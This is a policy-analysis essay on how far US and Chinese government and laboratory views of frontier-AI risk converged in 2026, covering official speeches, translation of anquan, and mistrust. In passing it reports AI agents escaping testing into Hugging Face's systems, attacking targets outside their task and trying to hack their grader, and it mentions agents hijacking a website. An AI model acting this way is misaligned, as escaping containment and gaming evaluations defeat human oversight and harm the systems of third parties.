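# US and Chinese views on the risks of frontier AI: how far they have converged, and why mistrust persists

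## The claim of convergence and how to test it

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government considers the technology important to its power and security. In 2026, officials and company heads in both countries warned more often, and in more similar language, that very advanced AI could do serious harm. The two governments also restricted more of each other's technology and accused each other more openly during this period. Specialists disagree about whether the two countries now see the risks the same way and how much it would matter if they did.

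Xiao Qian made the case for convergence in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026). She argued that both governments increasingly recognise AI safety and security as a strategic issue, and that strategic mistrust between them has also grown. Xiao is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so she is close to Chinese policy debates but does not speak for the government.

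Her evidence for the first half comes from laboratories and governments. In July Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, called for urgent action on the risks that may come with human-level AI. The Chinese laboratory leaders Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai publicly discussed the same prospect and safety evaluation. The Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security in June. A month later Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to AI safety, and asked that AI remain "always under human control".

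For the second half, she points to a series of disputes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) that came close to the best American models. People in Washington then argued over whether Chinese firms had relied on distillation, or training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The US Treasury Secretary suggested sanctions, and China's Ministry of Commerce complained of double standards. Washington restricted imports of some Chinese robots and power equipment on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and China's Alibaba then barred its staff from using it.

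Apart from the June documents, the listed signs of agreement are things people said, while the listed signs of mistrust include import restrictions and a company ban. This difference is reason enough to ask what sort of convergence Xiao has found. Others saw the opposite in the same season. A July briefing is titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026).

### Who decides

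American AI policy comes mainly from the White House. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration lists its achievements, mostly an action plan, a cyber strategy and executive orders, including one against a patchwork of state laws. The Commerce Department administers export controls and the Treasury imposes sanctions. Congress can legislate, and several states have done so.

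The Communist Party leadership under Xi sets China's direction. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has led on AI rules, and developers must file a model with it before launching a service to the public. The Ministry of Commerce responds to American trade measures.

The most important laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) on the Chinese side. Their leaders know the technology better than officials do, but they cannot make commitments for their governments.

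### The technology and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as AI improves. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly, as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

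Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly everything. The word gained a second, official meaning on 22 September 2026, when President Trump ordered that AI be called "super intelligence" in government documents, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. The order binds only federal agencies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*. It still makes texts harder to compare. When the White House boasts of "SI investment" on its page *Lead the World in SI*, it means investment in AI generally, so the phrase is not evidence that the administration expects machines beyond human ability.

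Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for a more severe case, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts differ widely on how likely that is. A leader who promises to keep AI under human control might mean preventing an agent from escaping a test environment, preventing humans from losing all authority, or maintaining state control over what chatbots tell the public.

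The *International AI Safety Report*, the work of more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks into three groups:

- **Malicious use**, in which people use AI to do harm on purpose. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- **Malfunction**, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Loss of control belongs here. Xiao cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from Z.ai helped to contain it.
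- **Systemic risk**, which arises from the way AI changes work, institutions and habits. Some studies find falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Xiao recommends these groups as an agenda for the official dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to start in May 2026, but she narrows the first one to misuse by *nonstate* actors. The Report's definition covers anyone who uses AI to cause harm, and the Report notes that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. Her version leaves out the kind of misuse the two governments most suspect each other of, so it is a sensible place to begin talks but a poor measure of how far their views agree. Support for the Report itself was also uneven. China was among the countries that nominated experts to its advisory panel, while the United States declined to support this edition.

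### One Chinese word for safety and security

In English, "safety" usually concerns harm in general, including accidents, while "security" implies an adversary. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, drew this contrast in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Chinese uses one word for both, *anquan* (安全), so the intended meaning depends on context. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that this makes Chinese debates about extreme risks harder to interpret. Some translators keep both meanings, as the newsletter ChinAI did when it gave a Chinese research paper the English title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

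Translation can complicate comparisons of US and Chinese views because the Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as either "safety" or "security". TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* in 2024. The English version translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title but as "security" in the first principle, on "putting equal emphasis on development and security".

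If the translator had written "development and safety", an engineer at an American laboratory could take the phrase as a promise to test models before release. If the translation says "security" instead, an American official may think of keeping chips and model weights away from adversaries. A Chinese official can understand the Chinese original to also include political security, meaning the stability of Party rule. All three could sign the sentence, but they would disagree once a regulator had to decide which model to block and why.

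The political reading has support in Chinese practice. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security". The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, compared the pledge with a technical standard to which ten of the signatories had contributed. According to its *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the standard lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. A set of sample questions associated with the standard treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

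The China Media Project concluded that the convergence many Western researchers saw in the pledge was "imagined". This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The same list includes risks that match international standards, as the group acknowledges, and a company can both censor its chatbot and worry about biological weapons. But the comparison does mean that researchers have to check agreement on *anquan* one risk at a time.

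### Strategic issue and strategic mistrust

A strategic issue is one that top leaders treat as affecting national security and the balance of power. Governments that see AI safety this way may still respond differently. For example, a government may want to share test methods with its rival if it fears accidents, or to cut the rival off if it fears the rival's models.

In March 2026, Xiao's *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* described how American policy had moved from treating AI as a general-purpose technology to treating it as a national security priority, and linked that shift to the erosion of trust. In September she counted the June documents, which place AI safety inside a national security framework, as a sign of convergence. Both judgements may be correct, in which case the national security framing has helped bring the two governments' concerns together while also making them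 more wary of each other.

Strategic mistrust is each state's belief that the other's long-term aims threaten its own core interests. The idea comes from *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (2012), by Kenneth Lieberthal and Wang Jisi. Lieberthal, an American specialist on China, described Washington's thinking, and Wang, a Chinese specialist on the United States, described Beijing's. Neither edited the other's account. They use "strategic" to mean long-term, not military.

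They held that such doubts are "perfectly compatible" with sincere efforts to cooperate. By their account, in early 2012 the two governments were holding more than sixty formal dialogues a year and their presidents had met ten times, yet distrust was growing. A new dialogue on AI is therefore weak evidence of trust, and mistrust does not show that either side is insincere about wanting to talk.

Lieberthal and Wang traced the distrust to three sources. The two countries have different political systems and values. Each understands the other's policymaking poorly, and so sees more planning and coordination in the other's actions than there is. And people in both countries believe that the gap in power is narrowing. AI adds to the last two. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a Chinese laboratory's choice is commercial or political, and a model like Kimi K3 suddenly makes a narrowing gap visible.

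They also noticed that Americans expected trust to grow out of practical cooperation, while Chinese officials preferred to define the relationship before cooperating. Xiao found much the same contrast over AI in 2026. This difference can make ordinary caution look like bad faith, because Washington sees Beijing avoiding practical work, and Beijing sees Washington asking for access before offering any assurance.

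Some of the 2012 assessment is out of date. Strategic distrust was more firmly established in Beijing than in Washington at the time, and most decision makers in Washington still thought a constructive relationship was possible. According to Xiao, Washington now increasingly treats China's frontier AI development as a strategic threat in itself.

### Four things that could converge

Two sides converge when they move toward the same position. A test of convergence has to compare their earlier positions with their current ones, since two governments that have always used the same phrase have not converged on it. It also has to assess words, domestic rules, conduct and joint commitments separately.

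| What could converge | What would count for convergence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Both governments name the same specific dangers, to audiences at home as well as abroad | Shared terms cover different dangers, or the warnings appear only at summits |
| Domestic rules | Both require developers to test for the same dangerous abilities and to act on the results | Rules with similar titles regulate different things, or only one side's rules bind |
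| Conduct | Authorities or laboratories delay, restrict or withdraw a valuable model because of a danger both recognise | Developers release models that failed such tests, and nobody enforces the rules |
| Joint commitments | Both governments accept the same written obligation and a way to check it | Talks produce only further talks, or the two sides publish incompatible accounts of what they agreed |

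Countries can converge in vocabulary without converging in regulation. Guo and Zhang (2026) argue that the major jurisdictions, including China and the United States, already share a vocabulary of safety, risk and accountability, while their regulations remain fundamentally different. They argue that the words refer to different things in each system, so more shared vocabulary would not bring the rules closer.

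In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks at home for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two exchange some information about threats and testing. He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. If he is right, the two countries' rules and conduct could converge considerably without a treaty, and the absence of joint commitments would be weak evidence of how seriously either side takes the danger.

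Conduct usually deserves more weight than words, because holding back a valuable model takes more sacrifice than giving a speech. Conduct is also harder to interpret. A laboratory may delay a release because it lacks computing power, or keep a model closed to protect its revenue, so the stated reason and the circumstances both matter.

### The same event, different causes

Two governments can fear the same event and blame different causes for it. Washington and Beijing would both regard an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down a power grid as a disaster. If they expect it to come from a terrorist group, they have a common opponent and a reason to share warnings. But each has also seen danger in the other country's technology. Washington has restricted Chinese power inverters as a cybersecurity risk, and a Chinese state database has warned of a backdoor in an American model.

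The protective measures then become a grievance themselves. Washington says its export controls, legal limits on selling advanced AI chips and other goods abroad, protect national security. Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao works, says China sees such measures as an attempt to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony. This is close to what theorists call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe.

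Accidents are open to the same dispute. In *Beyond the AI Race*, a May 2026 essay, Xiao warned that where trust is low, officials may mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a coordinated attack, and that because AI systems act quickly, officials have less time to check. Both governments could agree beforehand that malfunctions are dangerous and still disagree during an incident about whether it was a malfunction.

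## What the two governments say

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The Bletchley Declaration singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and also mentions "issues of control", meaning models that do not follow human intent.

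The Declaration was not binding, and the Biden administration, which signed it for the United States, left office fourteen months later. Still, both governments had endorsed it in 2023, so the similar language they use in 2026 is partly a return to what they had already said.

### 2025: Washington changes its language

In February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned other countries against building their digital infrastructure with authoritarian governments, clearly referring to China. The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed.

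In April Xi Jinping spoke about AI at a study session of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party. He said AI brought opportunities and risks that China had not met before. He called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Risk was a secondary theme, as most of the session concerned self-reliance, especially in advanced chips and basic software. But because Xi was addressing his own colleagues, his remarks are better evidence of his views than a speech to foreigners would be.

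In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump has also put the idea as "Whoever wins with AI wins." The plan is less dismissive of danger than Vance's speech. In it the administration accepted that the most powerful systems might soon pose "novel national security risks", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also acknowledged that researchers poorly understand how frontier models work internally, and asked for research on controlling them.

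Two other items in the plan moved away from agreement with China. One directed agencies to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write AI rules. The other directed the federal standards agency to delete references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. Chinese officials later put misinformation at the top of their list of AI risks.

### The phrase "human control"

Chinese officials spoke increasingly often about shared risk in 2026. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The Party newspaper *People's Daily* named AI safety and climate change as challenges for both countries.

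Apart from safety, Xi's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July covered open innovation, exchange between civilisations, and better global governance. These three themes mainly concern who shares in the technology and who writes the rules for it. Xi also objected to stretching the concept of national security, a complaint usually directed at American technology controls. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*, connected that passage with what China's security minister wrote two months later.

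At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and to keep it "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described the day's remarks as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi did not mention such a threat in the quoted words.

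On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors, the businessman John Thornton and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" so that AI would promote common prosperity and safeguard common security.

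Xi had already said almost all of this. He paired capability with responsibility in the White House remarks, and prosperity with security in the July speech. Wang's statement therefore adds little independent evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, but it is good evidence that other officials now repeat Xi's wording as the official line.

Xi's sentence requires little of anyone, because it does not specify what a person would have to do to keep control of a frontier model. The two countries' 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is different, because there it is fairly clear what a person has to do.

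### The security minister's list

The most detailed official account of Chinese fears came from Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, who heads China's main civilian intelligence service. On 13 September he published a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary, sets out the six risks in his order:

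1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to wage "cognitive war", which threatens political, institutional and ideological security.
2. AI makes it cheaper to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign intelligence services collect more secrets, and Chinese users leak data by using foreign AI products.
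4. Countries that lead in AI use entity lists, technology controls and closed systems to hold others back in the name of national security.
5. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data damage social governance, and the law cannot keep up.
6. AI changes warfare. Chen's example was the conflict of the United States and Israel with Iran.

Several of these items involve American companies or the American government, and American export policy is almost a risk category of its own. Chen did not discuss AI systems escaping their operators' control. Catherine Thorbecke pointed out in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that he did not mention human extinction either, and concluded that Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue agents.

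That is a fair reading of Chen, but a minister responsible for counter-espionage and political security can be expected to put spies and subversion near the top of his list. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that analysts have long linked to his ministry, published an essay in May warning that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises. Only days after Chen's article, the ministry also told the Chinese public about AI agents that it said had "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum", according to 中新网's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026), from the state-run China News Service.

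On 14 September a Reuters journalist asked China's foreign ministry about American technology executives who were calling for slower AI development. Spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*, read the reply as Beijing dismissing the whole affair as nonsense. But Guo did not deny any particular danger. He mentioned fear-mongering and confrontation together, which suggests that Beijing saw the calls for a slowdown partly as a competitive move.

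### The *Qiushi* essay

Two months later *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee, printed the warning that Chen had left out. Its 16 November issue carried the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), written under the pen name 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026).

The essay has three parts, which describe the dangers, explain why existing governance falls short, and propose remedies. The passage that drew attention abroad comes in the first part, at the end of a paragraph on risks that cross borders. Qing Yuan begins that paragraph with deepfakes, then turns to automated attacks on water and power systems and to military systems that leave commanders less time to decide. Qing Yuan finds it "more alarming still" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that in an "intelligence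 explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks to human survival might even appear.

Qing Yuan states as a present fact that models show signs of slipping their constraints, but hedges the claim about human survival twice and gives no probability or date for it. The author names no model or incident in support. Qing Yuan also writes in the first part that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-improvement, and that traditional evaluation cannot predict the limits of their abilities.

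The Chinese term for an intelligence explosion, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), can be read in two ways. In English, the term has a technical meaning: AI improves AI, and each improvement helps produce the next. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post about Chinese reactions to the essay, that some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The technical meaning better fits the sentence's reference to goals that depart from human expectations, but the sentence would be alarming on either reading.

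In the second part, Qing Yuan turns to politics and accuses unnamed "certain countries" of treating everything about AI as a security matter and using the technology as a political tool. Qing Yuan says they have imposed repeated export controls, split the global supply chain, and bypassed the United Nations to form small clubs. As a result, Qing Yuan argues, trust between major powers keeps falling, and cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment has become hard to advance.

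Qing Yuan's warning about AI and grievance against the United States therefore support each other. If no country can handle these dangers alone, then a country that blocks cooperation endangers everyone, and Qing Yuan strongly implies that the United States is that country. An American official could accept the premise and draw the opposite conclusion, that a technology this dangerous should not reach a rival.

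The proposed remedies are mild by comparison. Qing Yuan wants better tools for detecting risks, red lines, and human control at all times, while leaving industry room to experiment. Qing Yuan would begin cooperation with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Neither government would learn from these projects whether a frontier model was escaping its constraints. Qing Yuan expects small practical projects to build the trust needed for harder subjects, but the essay offers no specific remedy for the gravest risk it describes.

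jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan called the survival passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay's author never calls for slower development. Sheehan's judgement is as much about the outlet as the words. Chinese scientists and think tanks had already written in similar terms, but in November such language appeared in the Central Committee's journal.

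On 27 November the journal's website published a shortened version, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). It keeps the sentence on human survival but omits the passage on export controls. The editors reproduced only the essay's first part, so the omission does not necessarily mean a softer stance toward Washington. Republishing the warning does show that nobody had withdrawn it after eleven days.

### Trump's statements

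Trump's own remarks on AI show no consistent trend. Early in September he called fears about AI a hoax on Truth Social, his social network. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology instead of restraining it, and would reject any global mechanism to control it. Hours before meeting Xi, he wrote in a post that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) collects all of these remarks.

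The Department of Justice (DOJ) prosecutes people who have broken the law. As a guardrail, it would mostly act after the harm was done, against whoever misused a model. It would not test models before release, and it has no obvious way to deal with a system that escapes its operators' control.

Within a few weeks of each other in September, Trump dismissed fears of AI as a hoax and a Chinese spokesman complained of fear-mongering, while the heads of American AI laboratories were asking for a slower pace. Both governments' official position was that development should continue.

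Each side also attributed views to the other. Trump claimed in his post that leaving AI alone was "China's position also". China's foreign ministry published a readout, its own summary of the meeting, in which Trump says that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more. The White House had published no readout by the next morning, according to Stan. The remark about humanity's future would be among Trump's more serious on the subject, but for now the evidence for it is a Chinese official's paraphrase.

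A dispute over vocabulary followed the same pattern. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But Chinese state media still reported Wang speaking of AI in October and Xi doing so in November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for human control of AI and coordination against its safety risks. Trump told the summit that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two approaches.

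The two governments do disagree, but less than the headline suggests. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. The next day he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Trump can reject global rules and still want an arrangement with China. Xi and Wang want both global rules and an arrangement with the United States, preferably through bodies in which China has many supporters, so part of the disagreement is about who writes the rules.

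At about the same time, Trump said of superintelligence, "It may be too super." He uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so it is unclear whether he meant that AI could become too powerful, as the remark suggests. He did not say what should be done if he was right.

### Has Washington accepted catastrophic risk?

The Trump administration has accepted that someone with bad intentions could use a capable AI model to cause a catastrophe. Its Action Plan names weapons of mass destruction, and its June 2026 executive order deals with AI security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that talks with China would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to nonstate actors.

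The Trump administration has been less explicit about loss of control. The plan called for research on control on practical grounds, because the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. Trump's phrases "harmful elements" and "too super" could refer to the danger of AI acting on its own, but he did not state that danger in either remark. No text from his administration considered here comes as close to acknowledging a threat to human survival as the sentence in *Qiushi*.

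China's position is less lopsided than that comparison suggests. Xi has spoken about human control many times, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. But the explicit statement about survival comes from an author using a pen name, and Xi is not quoted saying anything nearly as strong.

### How much authority each text carries

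In China, a statement's authority depends on the speaker's rank and on how many people had to approve the wording. Xi's speeches carry the most authority because the rest of the system takes its wording from them. Qing Yuan describes the July speech as providing "fundamental guidance" for AI governance, and Wang's October remarks borrow Xi's wording. If Xi himself spoke of a threat to human survival, officials across the government would have to decide what it meant for their own work.

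Ministers come next. Wang sits on the Politburo and speaks for foreign policy as a whole, while Chen speaks with most authority on his ministry's field. A signed article by either man carries more weight than an essay in *Qiushi* under a pen name. The journal's editors answer to the Party leadership, so the essay shows that such a view is permitted and probably that someone senior wanted it aired, but not that the government has adopted it. Because it appeared under a pen name, the leadership can build on it or let it drop without contradicting any official.

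A spokesperson's reply is also official, but it is limited to what a journalist asked that day. Guo's three sentences are a reliable guide to what the ministry thought of American calls for a slowdown, but not to how China assesses the risk of losing control of AI.

American sources rank differently because so much depends on the president. The Action Plan went through the agencies that have to carry it out, and it sets out their tasks. Trump's Truth Social posts don't go through the agencies, but officials cannot safely ignore them because they come from the president. His position can also change quickly. In eight weeks he went from describing the DOJ as "our guardrail" to speaking of "joint guardrails". The written documents are the better guide to what agencies will do next month, but the posts and press conferences may be the better guide to what Trump might agree to in a room with Xi.

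A government's readout of a meeting is good evidence of what it wants the public to think its own leader said, but much weaker evidence about the other leader. Both governments approved every word of the Bletchley Declaration, so it is good evidence about each, but the US administration that approved it has since left office.

### Are the statements cheap?

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it. A government could praise human control of AI whether or not it feared the technology, because doing so doesn't require it to close a laboratory or delay a model. On this view, an observer can learn almost nothing from official statements. A related suspicion is that the Chinese statements are meant for foreigners, to make Beijing look responsible, appeal to developing countries, and present export controls as an obstacle to everyone's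 safety.

China's leaders also discuss AI risk with their own people, so the suspicion about foreign audiences can be tested. Xi raised AI risk with the Politburo in 2025. *Qiushi* is a Chinese-language journal for Party members. The State Security ministry publicised the hijacked website at home. 中新网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported that the Cyberspace Administration named five kinds of AI security risk in early September. Chinese media also passed on American warnings of extinction. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translated a *Global Times* report, carried on the state-run Guangming Online, about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

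Chinese leaders therefore voice the concern at home as well as abroad, but the emphasis changes with the audience. Xi and Wang speak to Americans about human control, while Chen, writing for Chinese officials, begins with political stability and discusses American hostility at some length. The survival warning also appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when Beijing knew that foreign analysts would be reading closely. It is still reasonable to suspect, more narrowly, that Chinese leaders emphasize to foreigners the part of their concern that foreigners are most likely to share.

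The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk, meaning statements that commit the speaker to nothing, can carry real information when the speaker's and the listener's interests partly overlap. The closer the interests, the more the listener can learn. Neither government gains from a runaway AI system or from terrorists with a biological weapon, so each has some reason to be truthful about these risks and to believe the other. Their statements about these risks therefore deserve more belief than their statements about their military programmes or how far they would slow down if the other did, because neither has much reason to be truthful about those.

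A statement also deserves more weight when it works against the speaker's other aims. China is promoting AI throughout its economy under its national "AI Plus" programme, which Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* describes alongside the ministry's warnings. A statement to officials in a Party journal that frontier models may escape control makes that programme slightly harder to justify. Trump has committed himself more heavily to growth. The menu on the web page for the White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a release about his interview from Shenzhen, lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the top priorities, ahead of the economy and national security. His brief remarks about harm are vague, but they deserve some weight because they did nothing for that message. Chen's complaint about technology controls deserves little, since he would have made it whether or not he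 feared AI.

These statements are not policy. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen wanted a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks set up swiftly. That demand can later be checked against what regulators do, whereas it is much harder to hold anyone to "always under human control."

### Risks named and left out

The two governments overlap most on cyberattacks and on misuse by criminals or terrorists. They differ most on political information and technology controls, where each lists the other's protective measure as a danger. The entries below come from the texts discussed above and use the Trump administration's statements for the United States. If a risk is omitted, it doesn't appear in these texts, but officials may have raised it elsewhere. The American entry on military AI relies on Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting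 in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Risk | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | Named in the Action Plan | Named by Chen and in *Qiushi* |
| Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons made with AI's help | Named in the Action Plan | Omitted by Chen and in *Qiushi*; biotechnology risk accepted at Bletchley in 2023 |
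| Spread of powerful models to nonstate actors | Named by Bessent as an aim of the talks | *Qiushi* names criminals' misuse of cheap and open tools |
| Loss of control | Research on control requested; Trump does not name the danger plainly | Xi repeats "human control"; *Qiushi* reports signs of escape; Chen omits it |
| Threat to human survival | Omitted; Trump called AI fears a hoax | Named once in *Qiushi* and reprinted; absent from Xi's quoted remarks and from Chen's list |
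| False or hostile political information | Action Plan removes misinformation from federal risk guidance | First on Chen's list; also in *Qiushi* |
| Military AI | Bessent says both leaders want humans involved in decisions | Named by Chen; *Qiushi* warns of misjudgement and rapid escalation |
| Export controls and technology monopoly | Omitted as a risk; Washington treats controls as protection | Named by Chen and in *Qiushi* |
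| Unequal access for developing countries | Omitted | Named in *Qiushi* |
| Regulation that stifles innovation | Named repeatedly by Trump | Not listed as a risk, though *Qiushi* wants room for industry to experiment |

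## What laboratory heads and scientists say

The heads of the leading American laboratories described the dangers of frontier AI more plainly in 2026 than Trump or Xi did. In May 2023, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two prominent Chinese scientists, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, signed it too. By September 2026, all three company heads supported slowing AI development.

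### Three calls for a slower pace

Hassabis, who is British and works in London, published first. His essay of 14 July, "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age", defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. TechRadar quoted him as saying AGI was "probably only a few short years away". He called current AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots".

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the United States to create a watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would fund the body, technical experts would staff it, and it would answer to the American government. Beijing has little reason to let such a body inspect Chinese models, so the plan would need a separate arrangement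 with China.

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind when he wrote this. Three weeks later, on 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a reorganisation in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*).

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said that since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. Two months later, Qing Yuan warned of the same process in *Qiushi*, calling it an "intelligence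 explosion".

His other reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei said a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few company heads give warnings this specific, and by September 2027 it will be possible to check whether models have become that capable.

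Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have learned little from extra time with that year's models, which could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. Current models show the faults that researchers need to study, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
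2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

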